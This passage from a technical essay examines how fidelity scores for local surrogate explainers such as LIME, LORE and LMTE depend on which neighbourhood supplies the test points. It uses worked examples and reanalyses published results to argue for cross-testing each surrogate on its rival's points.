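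$$g_Q=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}L_Q(g).$$

The advantage follows from the definition alone. Let $P$ be the distribution behind another method's neighbourhood, and let $g_P$ be the surrogate that this other method picks from the same class. Since $g_Q$ has the smallest loss on $Q$ and $g_P$ has the smallest loss on $P$,

$$L_Q(g_Q)\le L_Q(g_P)\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_P(g_P)\le L_P(g_Q).$$

This holds for every black box, even one that both surrogates describe badly. An analyst who tests both surrogates on $Q$ and finds that $g_Q$ performs better learns nothing about which method is better, because $g_Q$ could not have performed worse.

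In practice the analyst has a finite sample and picks the surrogate $\hat g$ with the smallest average loss $\hat L$ on that sample. Suppose the sample is large enough that $\hat L(g)$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $L_Q(g)$ for every $g$ in the class. Then

$$L_Q(\hat g)\le \hat L(\hat g)+\varepsilon\le \hat L(g_Q)+\varepsilon\le L_Q(g_Q)+2\varepsilon.$$

Each outer step switches between the true average and the sample average, which loosens the bound by $\varepsilon$. The middle step holds because no surrogate in the class beats $\hat g$ on the sample. So on fresh points from $Q$, no surrogate in the class, including one fitted elsewhere, can beat $\hat g$ by more than $2\varepsilon$.

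Real comparisons often break the conditions of this argument. LIME fits linear models and LORE fits trees, so neither inequality has to hold between them. Tree-growing procedures usually choose one split at a time, so they can miss the best tree. An analyst may also fit a surrogate by squared error but score it by label agreement, and the best surrogate on one measure may not be the best on the other.

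Weights cause a less obvious mismatch. LIME minimises a weighted loss, so its surrogate is near the best on the weighted distribution. An analyst who scores LIME on its own generated points but leaves out the weights is therefore testing it on a different neighbourhood from the one it was fitted to. The difference can be large under the package's default, where any locality comes from the weights.

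### Two lines and a parabola

The same black box, $f(x)=x^2$, gives a numerical example of the advantage at the target $x=1$. Line A is the least-squares fit to points spread uniformly from 0 to 2, and line B is the least-squares fit to points spread uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5.

To find them, write $x=1+u$, so that $f=1+2u+u^2$. On an interval where $u$ runs uniformly from $-h$ to $h$, the terms $u$ and $u^2$ are uncorrelated. The best line therefore keeps $1+2u$ and replaces $u^2$ by its average, $h^2/3$. This gives

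$$\text{A: } 2x-\tfrac{2}{3}\qquad\qquad \text{B: } 2x-\tfrac{11}{12}.$$

The residual is $u^2-h^2/3$, and its mean square is $4h^4/45$, which is 0.089 for $h=1$ and 0.0056 for $h=0.5$. The two fitted lines are parallel and 0.25 apart, so using either line on the other's interval gives a mean squared error $0.25^2=0.0625$ higher than that of the line fitted there.

| | Interval from 0 to 2 | Interval from 0.5 to 1.5 |
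|---|---|---|
| Squared error of line A | 0.089 | 0.068 |
| Squared error of line B | 0.151 | 0.0056 |
| $R^2$ of line A | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| $R^2$ of line B | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the black box's outputs | 1.42 | 0.34 |

Each line scores better than the other on its own interval, by both measures. But both have a slope of 2, so a user who takes the coefficient as the explanation gets the same answer from either. The lines differ only in the level of their output. At the target, where the black box gives 1, line A gives 1.33 and line B gives 1.08.

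Line A's squared error goes down when it leaves the interval it was made for, from 0.089 to 0.068. This looks like a contradiction of the previous argument, but that argument compares two surrogates on one set of points, and here one surrogate meets two sets. The change in a surrogate's loss between its own neighbourhood $Q$ and another neighbourhood $P$ has two parts:

$$L_P(g_Q)-L_Q(g_Q)=\underbrace{L_P(g_Q)-L_P(g_P)}_{\text{cost of the wrong fit}}+\underbrace{L_P(g_P)-L_Q(g_Q)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}.$$

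The extra error from the wrong fit is never negative for surrogates from one class. The difference in difficulty can have either sign, because it compares how well the class can do on $P$ with how well it can do on $Q$. For line A, the wrong fit adds 0.0625 to the error, but the shorter interval is easier for straight lines by 0.0833, so the error falls by 0.021. Line B goes from the shorter interval to the longer one, so both amounts add to its error, which rises by 0.146.

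Line A's $R^2$ drops from 0.94 to 0.80 on the shorter interval, even though its squared error also falls. The black box's outputs vary about a quarter as much there, so an offset of the same size takes up a larger share of their variance. An analyst who reported only squared error could say that line A improves away from its own neighbourhood, and one who reported only $R^2$ could say that it deteriorates. Both would be correct, because the line is closer to the black box's outputs on the shorter interval but accounts for a smaller share of their variation.

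### Easy points

A neighbourhood is easy when even a very simple surrogate can agree with the black box there. The black box may be almost linear over a small region, the points may lie so far from the decision boundary that its output barely changes, or nearly all of them may have the same label.

Burger measured how much the difficulty of imitating a black box can vary within one neighbourhood. The black box was a neural network trained on two interlocking crescents, and the 50 targets lay on its decision boundary. On fresh test points, the mean squared disagreement between the logistic surrogates and the network was 0.109 within 0.3 of the target and 0.044 more than 0.7 away. The score for the whole neighbourhood was 0.054 because the generator placed 78% of its points in the outer region and 4% in the inner one. The network is easier to imitate in the outer region, probably because it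 is nearly certain of its label there.

When a surrogate scores higher away from its own neighbourhood than on it, the points there are usually easier, as they were for line A. Lahiri and Edakunni report an example from a banknote dataset, where LIME's surrogate matched the black box's label on 97% of the points from their CTGAN and 88% of LIME's own points.

### The no-free-lunch theorem and its reach

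Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem resembles a general proof that surrogates do worse away from home, but it establishes something else. However well a surrogate $g^*$ fits its own neighbourhood $Z_1$, there is another neighbourhood $Z_2$ of the same target on which its largest loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$, the smallest worst-case loss in the class. The proof constructs $Z_2$. Search all possible inputs for the one where $g^*$ has its largest loss, and call it $x_{\text{adv}}$. Draw a straight segment from the target to $x_{\text{adv}}$ and let $Z_2$ be the uniform distribution on it. The largest loss on this segment is the loss at its far end, so

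$$\max_{z\in Z_2}\ell(f,g^*,z)=\max_{z}\ell(f,g^*,z)\ge\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\max_{z}\ell(f,g,z)=d(f,\mathcal{G}).$$

The inequality holds because $g^*$ is itself a member of the class.

For the parabola, allow inputs from 0 to 2 and use squared error. The line with the smallest worst-case error is $2x-\tfrac12$, which misses by one half at 0, 1 and 2, so $d=0.25$. Line B's largest squared error is 0.028 on its own interval and 0.84 on the full range, where it occurs at both 0 and 2. In the proof, $x_{\text{adv}}$ can therefore be 2, with the segment from 1 to 2 as the bad neighbourhood. The average squared error on that segment is 0.151. The theorem bounds the error at the worst point, but fidelity scores are nearly always averages, and here the average is below the bound.

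Line A's largest squared error on its own interval is 0.44, which exceeds 0.25, so the neighbourhood it was fitted on counts as the bad one in the theorem. This shows that the theorem is not about moving a surrogate away from its fitting neighbourhood. The proof never uses the good fit on $Z_1$, so the conclusion would hold even for a line drawn at random. A surrogate's advantage on its own neighbourhood follows from the definition of the minimiser, and the result to cite for it is the pair of inequalities above.

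The bad neighbourhood can also be too small for anyone to notice. Suppose a black box equals $2x$ on the interval from 0 to 2, except on a stretch of width 0.001 in the middle, where its output jumps by 1. A straight line cannot fit the jump, so $d$ is again 0.25. The surrogate $2x$ has an average squared error of 0.0005, and a sample of 500 random test points would miss the jump 78% of the time. Most users would accept this surrogate, but the theorem still applies to it because the theorem does not depend on how often real inputs would fall in that stretch.

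When the black box belongs to the surrogate's own class, the theorem implies nothing, and the argument from the minimiser no longer gives a strict inequality. If $f(x)=2x$, the least-squares lines for both intervals are exactly $2x$, so both inequalities become equalities.

An experiment in the same paper is more informative about ordinary practice than the theorem is. Han and colleagues applied seven explanation methods to 100 predictions from a neural network that estimates life expectancy from a country's health and economic data. For each explanation, they altered the features it ranked least important and measured how much the network's output changed. If the ranking is good, the output should stay almost the same.

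LIME and four other methods did best when features were set to zero. All five build their explanations by switching features off or scaling them towards zero. When random noise was added instead, the remaining two methods, SmoothGrad and plain gradients, did best. SmoothGrad averages the black box's gradient over noisy copies of the input, and plain gradients are its limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Each group therefore did best under the kind of change its own explanations are based on. An evaluator's choice of change would thus have determined which methods did best, although the measure is not fidelity, because it does not use the surrogate's output.

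### How published comparisons choose their test points

Guidotti's team later extended LORE to LORE_sa ("stable and actionable"), which runs the genetic generator five times, fits a tree to each neighbourhood and merges the five trees into one. They measure fidelity as label agreement on the neighbourhood "generated by the local method", so each method has its own test set. Averaged over datasets and black boxes, the scores are 0.996 for LORE, 0.992 for LORE_sa and 0.904 for LIME.

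Guidotti's team acknowledges that a high score reflects both the generator and the learning algorithm. This makes it hard to rank the methods, because the two LORE versions could lead because of better surrogates, easier points or both. Some other scores are even harder to interpret. MAPLE, which combines random forests with a linear model, and BRL, which learns a list of rules, do not generate neighbourhoods, so the definition does not specify which points produced their scores of 0.949 and 0.869. Anchor returns a single rule, and its fidelity of 0.912 is identical to its precision, the share of points under the rule that have the predicted label. If its score covers only the points under the rule, Anchor had a narrower task than LIME, whose surrogate makes a prediction everywhere.

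An experiment in the paper's appendix comes close to isolating the generator. Guidotti's team replaced the genetic generator with a purely random one and left the rest of LORE_sa alone:

| Dataset | Fidelity, genetic points | Fidelity, random points |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| German (credit applicants) | 1.00 | 0.89 |

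However, the test points changed along with the fitting points. The genetic points may have produced better trees, or they may have been easier to label, and scoring both trees on both sets would have shown which. The paper contains some evidence that the points were easier. On COMPAS, the genetic generator separated the points with the target's label from the others much more clearly than the random one did (0.54 against 0.14, where the maximum is 1), and a tree can easily distinguish groups that lie far apart. On Adult, the separation was nearly the same (0.16 against 0.12), yet the gap in fidelity was the widest of the three, so separation explains at most part of the gap.

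On the German credit data, LORE_sa's main rule covered 87% of the genetic neighbourhood on average, and the black box gave the target's label to almost every point under the rule, so at least 87% of the points must have had that label. The generator is supposed to produce both labels in equal numbers, but it evidently did not do so here. A surrogate that always predicts the target's label explains nothing, yet it would have scored at least 0.87. LORE_sa's perfect score is therefore an improvement of at most 0.13, compared with 0.50 on a balanced neighbourhood.

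Maaroof and colleagues define fidelity on the same set of generated neighbours that they use to train the surrogate tree. They compare the original LORE with two variants. Guided-LORE replaces the genetic algorithm with a search that moves outward from the target one feature at a time, and C-LORE-F adapts the size of those moves to each feature. With two types of black box, all three methods score 0.98 or 0.99, so close to perfect that the measure can't be used to rank them.

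Agreement under the counterfactual rules (cl-fidelity) is only 0.43 to 0.59, and agreement on single examples constructed from those rules (c-hit) is 0.41 to 0.58. These figures are compatible with the overall scores only if the counterfactual rules cover very few of the generated points. With the first black box, LORE scores 0.98 overall and 0.45 under the counterfactual rules. If both scores are plain agreement rates on one set of points, the points under those rules can make up no more than about $0.02/0.55$, or 4%, of the set. This is a rough estimate, because the published figures are averages over many targets, but it explains how a surrogate can score almost perfectly on its own neighbourhood while its counterfactual rules agree with the black box only about half the time. Maaroof and colleagues call the counterfactual results poor and suspect that the quality of the counterfactual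 examples is the cause.

The experiments in *ABLE* separate fitting data from test data more carefully. The method, Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation, starts from 150 points close to the target. It changes each point just enough to flip the black box's label, then changes the result just enough to flip the label back. This gives a pair of altered points on opposite sides of the decision boundary. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to all the pairs, and it is tested on separate neighbours of the target that have not been altered this way. Because the fitting points lie at the boundary and the test points surround the target, ABLE gains less from a match between the two distributions than an ordinary surrogate would.

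The methods' test points also differ in difficulty. For LIME and three of its variants, the test points come from each method's own sampler. Over six datasets and three types of neural network, the best version of ABLE has an average $R^2$ of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME and 0.612 for the best LIME variant. Every feature was rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ABLE's test points lie within a distance of 0.2 from the target. On Covertype, a forestry dataset with 54 features, a shift of 0.2 changes a typical feature by about 0.03 standard deviations. A sampler that moves every feature by a full standard deviation, as LIME's normally does, puts its points about 7 units away, more than 35 times as far. For one of the networks on this dataset, ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME 0.026.

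A smooth black box is almost linear over a very small region, so those two scores may reflect the regions as much as the methods. The published table does not test LIME's surrogate on ABLE's points, so it is unclear whether it would have done well there or failed there too. The missing weights in the $R^2$ formula are a less likely explanation for LIME's low average. GLIME, one of the variants, builds the weights into its sampler, so an unweighted test suits it, yet it also averaged 0.502.

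ABLE also used fidelity to choose the radius. With 150 points, average fidelity rose from 0.890 at a radius of 1 to 0.908 at a radius of 0.2, and the paper used 0.2 for all later experiments. The radius also determines where the test points lie, so this choice selected an easier test as well as a better setting. But the gain was only 0.018, far too small to account for ABLE's lead of 0.4 over LIME.

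### The case for testing a method on its own points

Own-neighbourhood tests are legitimate because the neighbourhood a method generates defines the region its surrogate is meant to describe, and fresh points from that region show whether it does so accurately. A cross-test can penalise the surrogate for errors outside that region. Line B fits the parabola poorly near zero, but this doesn't matter to a user who only cares about inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. Han and colleagues make the same point about explanations that disagree, each of which can be accurate in its own domain.

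The defence depends on whether the region the generator samples is also the region the user cares about. Burger adds that anyone studying hypothetical inputs should state that goal, and that anyone describing plausible records should not substitute an artificial population without saying so.

Low scores on these tests are more informative than high ones because high scores have more possible causes. For example, a surrogate may score well because the region is so easy that a constant would do nearly as well. If a surrogate is close to the best of its class on its own neighbourhood but still scores badly on fresh points, the whole class is too simple for that region, and more careful fitting will not help. LIME's score of 0.026 on Covertype suggests that a linear model does hardly better than a constant on LIME's own points, regardless of what ABLE scored elsewhere.

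An analyst comparing methods can test them all on the same points, for example by drawing the points within a set radius of the target, as *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* do. No surrogate then scores higher because its test points were easier. A shared test set can still favour the method whose fitting neighbourhood resembles it most. In the example of the two lines and the parabola, if either interval is used as the common test set, the line fitted on that interval scores better.

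## Testing each surrogate on its rival's neighbourhood

A cross-test replaces the single shared test set with two, one from each method's generator. The analyst fits each surrogate on points from its own generator, draws test points from both generators, and scores both surrogates on both sets. For LIME and LMTE, the method that fits a linear model tree to points from a CTGAN, the design looks like this:

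| Surrogate | Tested on CTGAN points | Tested on LIME's points |
|---|---|---|
| LMTE's linear model tree | Own neighbourhood | Rival's neighbourhood |
| LIME's linear model | Rival's neighbourhood | Own neighbourhood |

Each column compares two surrogates on the same points, so neither gets an easier test. Each row shows one surrogate's scores on both sets of points. The difference between those scores combines the effect of testing the surrogate on a neighbourhood it was not fitted to with the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Papers that test every method on its own neighbourhood compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, so both the surrogate and the points change.

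If one surrogate scores higher in both columns, the ranking is the same whichever of the two generators supplies the test data. If a different surrogate scores higher in each column, someone has to decide which inputs matter before judging which method is more faithful.

### The LMTE cross-test

Lahiri and Edakunni published all four scores for seven datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. The outcome is numerical in three of the datasets and a class in the other four. For each dataset they used a random forest as the black box, trained on all the data except the 25 targets, and both generators produced 500 synthetic points per target.

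They centred LIME's sampling on the target and switched off discretisation, LIME's default step of replacing each number with a range such as "income between 600 and 1,100". For classification, LMTE's trees had at most four levels of splits and a logistic regression in each leaf. For numerical outcomes, the trees had at most two levels and used ordinary linear regressions.

The first four rows of the table give mean label agreement, where higher is better. The last three give the median RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the black box's outputs, where lower is better.

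| Dataset | Tree, CTGAN points | LIME, CTGAN points | Tree, LIME's points | LIME, LIME's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts | **0.98** | 0.72 | 0.74 | **0.89** |
| Breast | **0.99** | 0.91 | 0.62 | **0.93** |
| BankNote | **0.99** | 0.97 | 0.81 | **0.88** |
| Pima | **0.98** | 0.83 | 0.79 | **0.90** |
| ForestFire | **0.55** | 1.17 | 14.29 | **0.83** |
| Abalone | **0.42** | 1.71 | 1.70 | **0.46** |
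| AutoMpg | **0.24** | 0.89 | 1.20 | **0.58** |

The tree scores better than LIME on CTGAN points for all seven datasets, and LIME scores better on its own points for all seven. The paper gives no error bars and 25 targets is a small sample, but if a coin flip decided each of these 14 comparisons, this pattern would occur about once in 16,000 tries.

Over the four classification tasks, the tree averages 0.985 on its own neighbourhood and 0.74 on LIME's, while LIME averages 0.90 on its own and 0.86 on the tree's. Averaged over both neighbourhoods, the two are nearly tied, at 0.86 for the tree and 0.88 for LIME. A paper that reported only the own-neighbourhood scores would show the tree well ahead.

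LIME's seven wins on its own points are more surprising than the trees' lead on CTGAN points, because LIME's surrogate is less flexible. A linear model tree with no splits is a linear model, so trees can draw every boundary that LIME's surrogate can, and many others. That flexibility alone could explain the trees' lead.

Moving a surrogate from its own points to its rival's worsens its score in thirteen of fourteen cases. The exception is LIME on BankNote. The tree still scores better there, as usual, and the CTGAN points for this dataset are probably easy. The 20 banknotes most similar to a forged one may nearly all be forged, and a CTGAN trained on them would then produce points with nearly all the same label. This is a guess, because Lahiri and Edakunni do not report label shares. Without those shares, it is also hard to judge the tree's 0.62 on Breast, which may be worse than always answering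 with the more common label.

### Regression scores far from home

In regression, five of the six scores on a rival's points are above 1, which is worse than always predicting the mean. On Abalone, LIME scores 1.71 and the tree 1.70, so they are equally useless for describing what the forest does on those points.

The tree's score of 14.29 on ForestFire corresponds to an $R^2$ of about −203. The score is a median, so at least 13 of the 25 targets had a ratio that high or higher, and a few outliers cannot explain it.

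The likely cause is extrapolation. A regression forest averages the outcomes of training records, so its output never leaves their range, but the linear model in a leaf keeps rising or falling as its inputs do. Suppose the black box equals $x$ between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 beyond that. A linear model fitted inside this range has no error there, but on test points spread normally around zero with a standard deviation of 15, its standardised error is about 14.5. Steep coefficients can cause equally large errors closer to the fitting points. If the 20 records used to train the CTGAN hardly differ in some feature, the fitting points barely constrain its coefficient, and an error in that coefficient has little effect until the feature varies more.

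Label agreement does not show failures of this size, because a leaf whose predicted probability is far off still makes only one error per point, and the score cannot fall below zero. The contrast between 0.74 in classification and 14.29 in regression is therefore due more to the two measures than to the two kinds of task.

### Are LIME's points merely noisier?

Lahiri and Edakunni attribute the result to the quality of the data. They point out that LIME's surrogate does better on CTGAN points than the tree does on LIME's points. They conclude that CTGAN points represent the locality with less noise, and that the noise in LIME's points makes them difficult for the tree.

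The observation holds for only five of the seven datasets. The exceptions are Hearts, where the tree scores 0.74 on LIME's points and LIME scores 0.72 on the tree's, and Abalone, where the tree is ahead by 0.01. The comparison also changes the surrogate and the points together, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

"Noise" cannot mean wrong labels here, because the black box itself labels every point. It could mean that LIME's points are so scattered that no simple model can follow the forest across them. In that case a tree fitted on those points would do badly too, and another table in the same paper contains exactly this test. There Lahiri and Edakunni fitted the same kind of tree to LIME's points and scored it on LIME's points:

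| Dataset | Tree fitted on CTGAN points | Tree fitted on LIME's points | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Breast | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| BankNote | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Pima | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| ForestFire | 14.29 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Abalone | 1.70 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| AutoMpg | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The tree fitted on LIME's points beats LIME everywhere, and in classification it scores almost the same as trees on CTGAN points, averaging 0.98 against 0.985. An ordinary decision tree of the kind LORE uses also reaches 0.97 or more on three of the four classification tasks, and 0.90 on Hearts. In regression, trees have about the same error on LIME's points as on CTGAN points for ForestFire (0.56 against 0.55), a lower error for Abalone (0.33 against 0.42) and a higher error for AutoMpg (0.40 against 0.24). These results look like distribution shift, where a tree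 is fitted on one distribution and tested on another, rather than data that a simple model can't fit.

Every own-neighbourhood score here was measured on the same points used to fit the surrogate. A tree with four levels of splits has up to 16 leaves, so each leaf's logistic regression may be fitted to only about 31 of the 500 points, and the tree could have memorised some of them. The 0.98 may therefore be too high, and the fall to 0.74 may be due to both memorisation and distribution shift.

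The published numbers still put limits on the mixture. LIME's linear surrogate, which has less room to memorise because it has far fewer coefficients, agrees with the forest on 90% of LIME's points. A tree without splits is a linear model, so the best possible tree must do about as well or better. Even if everything above 0.90 came from memorisation, a tree fitted on CTGAN points would therefore fall 0.16 short of the best possible tree on LIME's points. If there was no memorisation, the shortfall is 0.24. The whole fall is 0.245, so memorisation and harder points together account for at most 0.085, or about a third of it.

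LIME also loses less than the tree when the points change for a simpler reason, which is that its points are more spread out. LIME spreads them by the standard deviation of the whole training set, while the CTGAN imitates 20 close neighbours, so the CTGAN's points mostly lie inside the region that LIME's points cover. LIME's surrogate was therefore fitted to points around the region where it is now tested, while the tree has to extrapolate. The two lines fitted to a parabola behaved the same way, although the two intervals were equally noisy.

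Someone who wants to know how the forest treats realistic neighbours of the target can still prefer LMTE, because CTGAN points are closer to being such neighbours and the tree matches the forest more closely on them. But that preference depends on what the explanation is for, and the cross-test adds no support for it.

A drop in fidelity on new data can have more than one cause. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fits a linear surrogate to a neural network trained on California house prices, and reports that the surrogate's fidelity falls to 0.289 on the tenth of homes in the lowest-income areas but stays stable on the highest-income tenth. The paper attributes the drop to the network being highly nonlinear at the low end. That may be right, but a surrogate fitted mainly on other homes could also do badly if the network were perfectly linear there with a different slope. Fitting a new linear surrogate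 only to homes in the low-income areas, and testing it on other homes from those areas, would show which explanation is correct.

### Separating the surrogate from its generator

LMTE differs from LIME in both its surrogate and its generator, so a two-by-two cross-test can't say which of them produced a win. That takes every class of surrogate fitted on every generator's points and tested on every generator's points. With two classes and two generators there are eight scores, and Lahiri and Edakunni's tables contain five of them. Averaged over the four classification tasks, they are:

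| Surrogate | Fitted on | Tested on CTGAN points | Tested on LIME's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | LIME's points | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Linear model | CTGAN points | not reported | not reported |
| Linear model tree | LIME's points | not reported | 0.98 |
| Linear model tree | CTGAN points | 0.985 | 0.74 |

The last column has enough entries to take LIME's lead apart. LIME beats the tree from the CTGAN points by 0.16 there. The tree loses 0.24 because of where the analyst fitted it and gains 0.08 from belonging to a more flexible class:

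$$0.90-0.74=(0.98-0.74)-(0.98-0.90).$$

Part of the 0.08 may arise because LIME fits its model by minimising weighted squared error but is tested with an unweighted label score, rather than because the model is linear.

The empty cells matter for choosing between the methods. If a linear model fitted on CTGAN points also scored about 0.98 on them, the tree would be needlessly complex there. If a tree fitted on LIME's points also did well on CTGAN points, it would be the best surrogate on both test sets, and there would be much less reason to train a CTGAN.

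How badly a two-by-two can mislead is easy to see with the parabola $f(x)=x^2$ and its two intervals, from 0 to 2 (wide) and from 0.5 to 1.5 (narrow). Besides the straight line, add a small tree that splits at $x=1$ and fits a separate line on each side. The mean squared errors, calculated over the whole interval so that memorisation plays no part, are:

| Surrogate | Fitted on | Tested on wide | Tested on narrow |
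|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Wide | 0.089 | 0.068 |
| Line | Narrow | 0.151 | 0.0056 |
| Tree | Wide | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Tree | Narrow | 0.042 | 0.0003 |

Suppose one method fits the tree on the wide interval and another fits the line on the narrow one. On the narrow test set, both have an error of exactly 1/180, even though the surrogate and the generator each make a large difference there. Replacing the line with a tree, with both fitted on the narrow interval, divides the error by 16. Fitting the tree on the narrow interval instead of the wide one also divides the error by 16. These effects cancel when the two methods are compared, so a reader with only the two-by-two would wrongly think that neither the surrogate nor the generator makes any difference on that test set.

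The complete version takes little more computation than the usual one. For each target, the analyst draws two separate batches from each generator, one for fitting and one for testing, and fits every class of surrogate to each fitting batch. The analyst should choose settings such as tree depth using part of the fitting batch, never the test batch. With two generators and batches of 500, this takes 2,000 queries to the black box per target. Adding another class of surrogate takes no more queries, because the batches are already labelled. A constant fitted to each fitting batch is a useful extra row in the results table. Differences should be calculated for each target before averaging, because some targets are much harder than others.

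If fresh test points come from the same trained CTGAN as the first batch, both batches share any errors the network made in modelling the 20 neighbours. Drawing the fresh points from a second CTGAN, trained on the same neighbours with a different random start, gives a stricter test. The equivalent for LORE is to run the genetic algorithm again.

### Partial versions in other papers

Other papers cover parts of this grid. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos kept the generator and changed the surrogate. Burger kept the linear surrogate, changed the sampler and scored everything on the same held-out records.

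*Beyond Linear Surrogates* changes the generator and the surrogate one at a time. It compares LIME with LEMON and its own method, HF-LIME. LEMON and HF-LIME both draw points from a ball around the target, but LEMON fits a linear surrogate to them, while HF-LIME fits a piecewise-linear model called MARS. The paper tests all three methods on points from the ball. Going from LIME to LEMON changes mainly the generator and lowers the RMSE by 47% on average. Going from LEMON to HF-LIME changes the surrogate and lowers the RMSE by a further 32%. For example, for a random forest on a wine dataset at a kernel width of 0.5, the RMSE is 0.185 with LIME, 0.082 with LEMON and 0.030 with HF-LIME.

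The generator thus accounts for more of the improvement than the surrogate does, but this was measured on test points from the generator that LEMON and HF-LIME share. The published comparison does not include MARS fitted on LIME's points, so it does not show how much of the second gain depends on the ball.

LIME's handicap in this test differs somewhat from the tree's in the LMTE study. The ball sampler is designed to mimic LIME's weights, so all three methods are fitted to roughly the same region, but LIME has very little data there. If it draws each of the wine dataset's 13 features around the target with a standard deviation of 1, the average weight at a kernel width of 0.5 is $3^{-13}$, or one in 1.6 million. All 5,000 default points then have a total weight of about 0.003, and the few nearest points and the ridge penalty determine the fit. A much larger sample would eventually fix this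 problem, but it wouldn't help a surrogate fitted to the wrong region.

Guidotti and colleagues trained the same type of decision tree on points from each of five generators, but scored each tree on its own training points. The F1 score was 0.993 for LORE's genetic points, 0.855 for the 100 records nearest to the target, 0.904 for those records plus random points, 0.965 for the same mixture with the rarer label oversampled, and 0.869 for a selection from the mixture.

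The hit score is the only measure in the comparison that uses the same test data whichever generator the analyst chooses, though it tests just one point per target, the target itself. On that score, the oversampled random points beat LORE by 0.968 to 0.962, and LORE's lead over the plain mixture shrinks from 0.089 to 0.016.

Lahiri and Edakunni also compared LIME, LORE and LMTE end to end, each with its own neighbourhood of 500 points, for 50 targets in each of three datasets:

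| Dataset | LIME | LORE | LMTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| COMPAS | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Adult | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

LORE ranks first throughout, but Lahiri and Edakunni left it out of their cross-test. Given what happened to LMTE's lead over LIME on the other datasets, there is little reason to trust this ranking on points drawn from another method's neighbourhood.

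### Whether the surrogates can take the same inputs

A cross-test assumes that both surrogates accept any point from either generator. This is awkward for LIME in its usual form, which uses discretisation. For an applicant with an income of 800, the linear model's input is only whether that income falls in the same range as the target's. Two applicants in the same ranges therefore get the same output from the surrogate, even if the black box gives them very different outputs. Lahiri and Edakunni avoided this by turning discretisation off.

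*bLIMEy* (2019), which breaks surrogate explainers into interchangeable components, objects to such comparisons. It criticises an earlier experiment by Laugel and colleagues, who replaced LIME's generator with a more local one, for running LIME without discretisation. It argues that this compromised the algorithm and made the two methods incomparable. The objection is fair if the aim is to judge the explanations that LIME's users normally receive. It matters less in a test of generators, because the readable representation is another component that the analyst can hold fixed. The results then apply to LIME without discretisation, and a careful paper would also report results for LIME with it.

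A black box with a known answer can reveal such mismatches before they affect the results. If the black box is linear, a linear surrogate should match it on both generators' points, and any drop in fidelity on the rival's points must come from the fitting or from how the surrogate's inputs are encoded. Han and colleagues proposed a similar check, called model recovery, and ran it on a linear regression. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad returned the regression's weights. LIME and KernelSHAP, in versions that switch features on and off, returned each weight multiplied by the target's value for that feature. Those numbers are correct for on-off inputs, but an analyst who applied them directly to ordinary inputs in a cross-test would record a failure unrelated to the neighbourhood.

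### When a change of sampler hardly matters

The reversal in the LMTE study does not always occur. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) wanted to let a bank prove that it had computed a customer's explanation correctly without revealing its model. The cryptography makes every step of LIME computationally demanding, so they looked for variants that would need less computation and be just as faithful. Their four variants drew the fitting points from either a normal or a uniform distribution, and either used or dropped LIME's distance weights.

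Each variant fitted a linear surrogate to 300 points and kept five features. Yadav and colleagues then measured label agreement on 1,000 test points around each of 50 targets, on three datasets about income and credit. They ran the test once on normally distributed points with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each feature, and once on uniform points no more than 0.2 from the target on any feature. The fitting points came from the same two kinds of distribution, so the two runs tested each variant on both its own kind of points and its rival's.

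For neural networks, the error bars of the four variants overlapped heavily, and switching the test from normal to uniform points changed the results very little. The results for random forests were much the same. Yadav and colleagues suggest that in such small neighbourhoods neither the sampler nor the weights matter much.

A short calculation supports them. With $d$ features, a typical point from the normal sampler lies about $0.2\sqrt d$ from the target, and the kernel width in the experiments is $0.75\sqrt d$. Its weight is therefore

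$$\exp\left(-\left(\frac{0.2}{0.75}\right)^2\right)\approx 0.93,$$

whatever the number of features. A typical uniform point has a weight of about 0.98. Nearly all the points count almost fully, so dropping the weights changes next to nothing. The two samplers are also close relatives. Both centre on the target and draw every feature separately, and a typical normal point is only about 1.7 times as far out as a typical uniform one. The generators in the LMTE study differ in size, in shape and in whether the features vary together.

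The sampler mattered more in the experiments with BorderLIME, a variant that first looks for the nearest point with a different label and builds the surrogate there. BorderLIME did noticeably better when its fitting points were drawn from a normal distribution than from a uniform one. On two of the datasets, however, tripling the number of uniform points closed the gap. This suggests that the problem there was too little fitting data rather than a mismatch between the fitting and test distributions, which more data would not fix.

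So a stable ranking in a cross-test is less informative the more similar the generators are. Yadav and colleagues could reasonably use theirs to pick the variant that needs less computation for small neighbourhoods, but it would not show that their surrogates remain faithful on points like those generated by LORE or a CTGAN.

### Making the black box easier to explain

Plumb and colleagues tested transfer between neighbourhoods by changing the black box while keeping the explanation methods the same. Their technique, ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization), adds a penalty to the training of a neural network. For each training record, it samples points around the record, fits a linear model to the network's outputs at those points, and penalises the linear model's error. The network learns to be accurate while staying nearly linear in small regions.

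For the penalty, they used normally distributed points with a standard deviation of 0.5, on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They then explained the trained network with LIME and with MAPLE. MAPLE's neighbourhood comes from the data and played no part in the penalty, so they regarded MAPLE as a test of whether optimising for one neighbourhood helps with another. They scored both explainers by mean squared disagreement on the same test points, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1.

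| Dataset | LIME, without and with the penalty | Reduction | MAPLE, without and with the penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 0.041 → 0.011 | 73% | 0.018 → 0.0015 | 92% |
| Communities | 0.110 → 0.079 | 28% | 0.31 → 0.24 | 23% |
| Housing | 0.140 → 0.057 | 59% | 0.066 → 0.033 | 50% |
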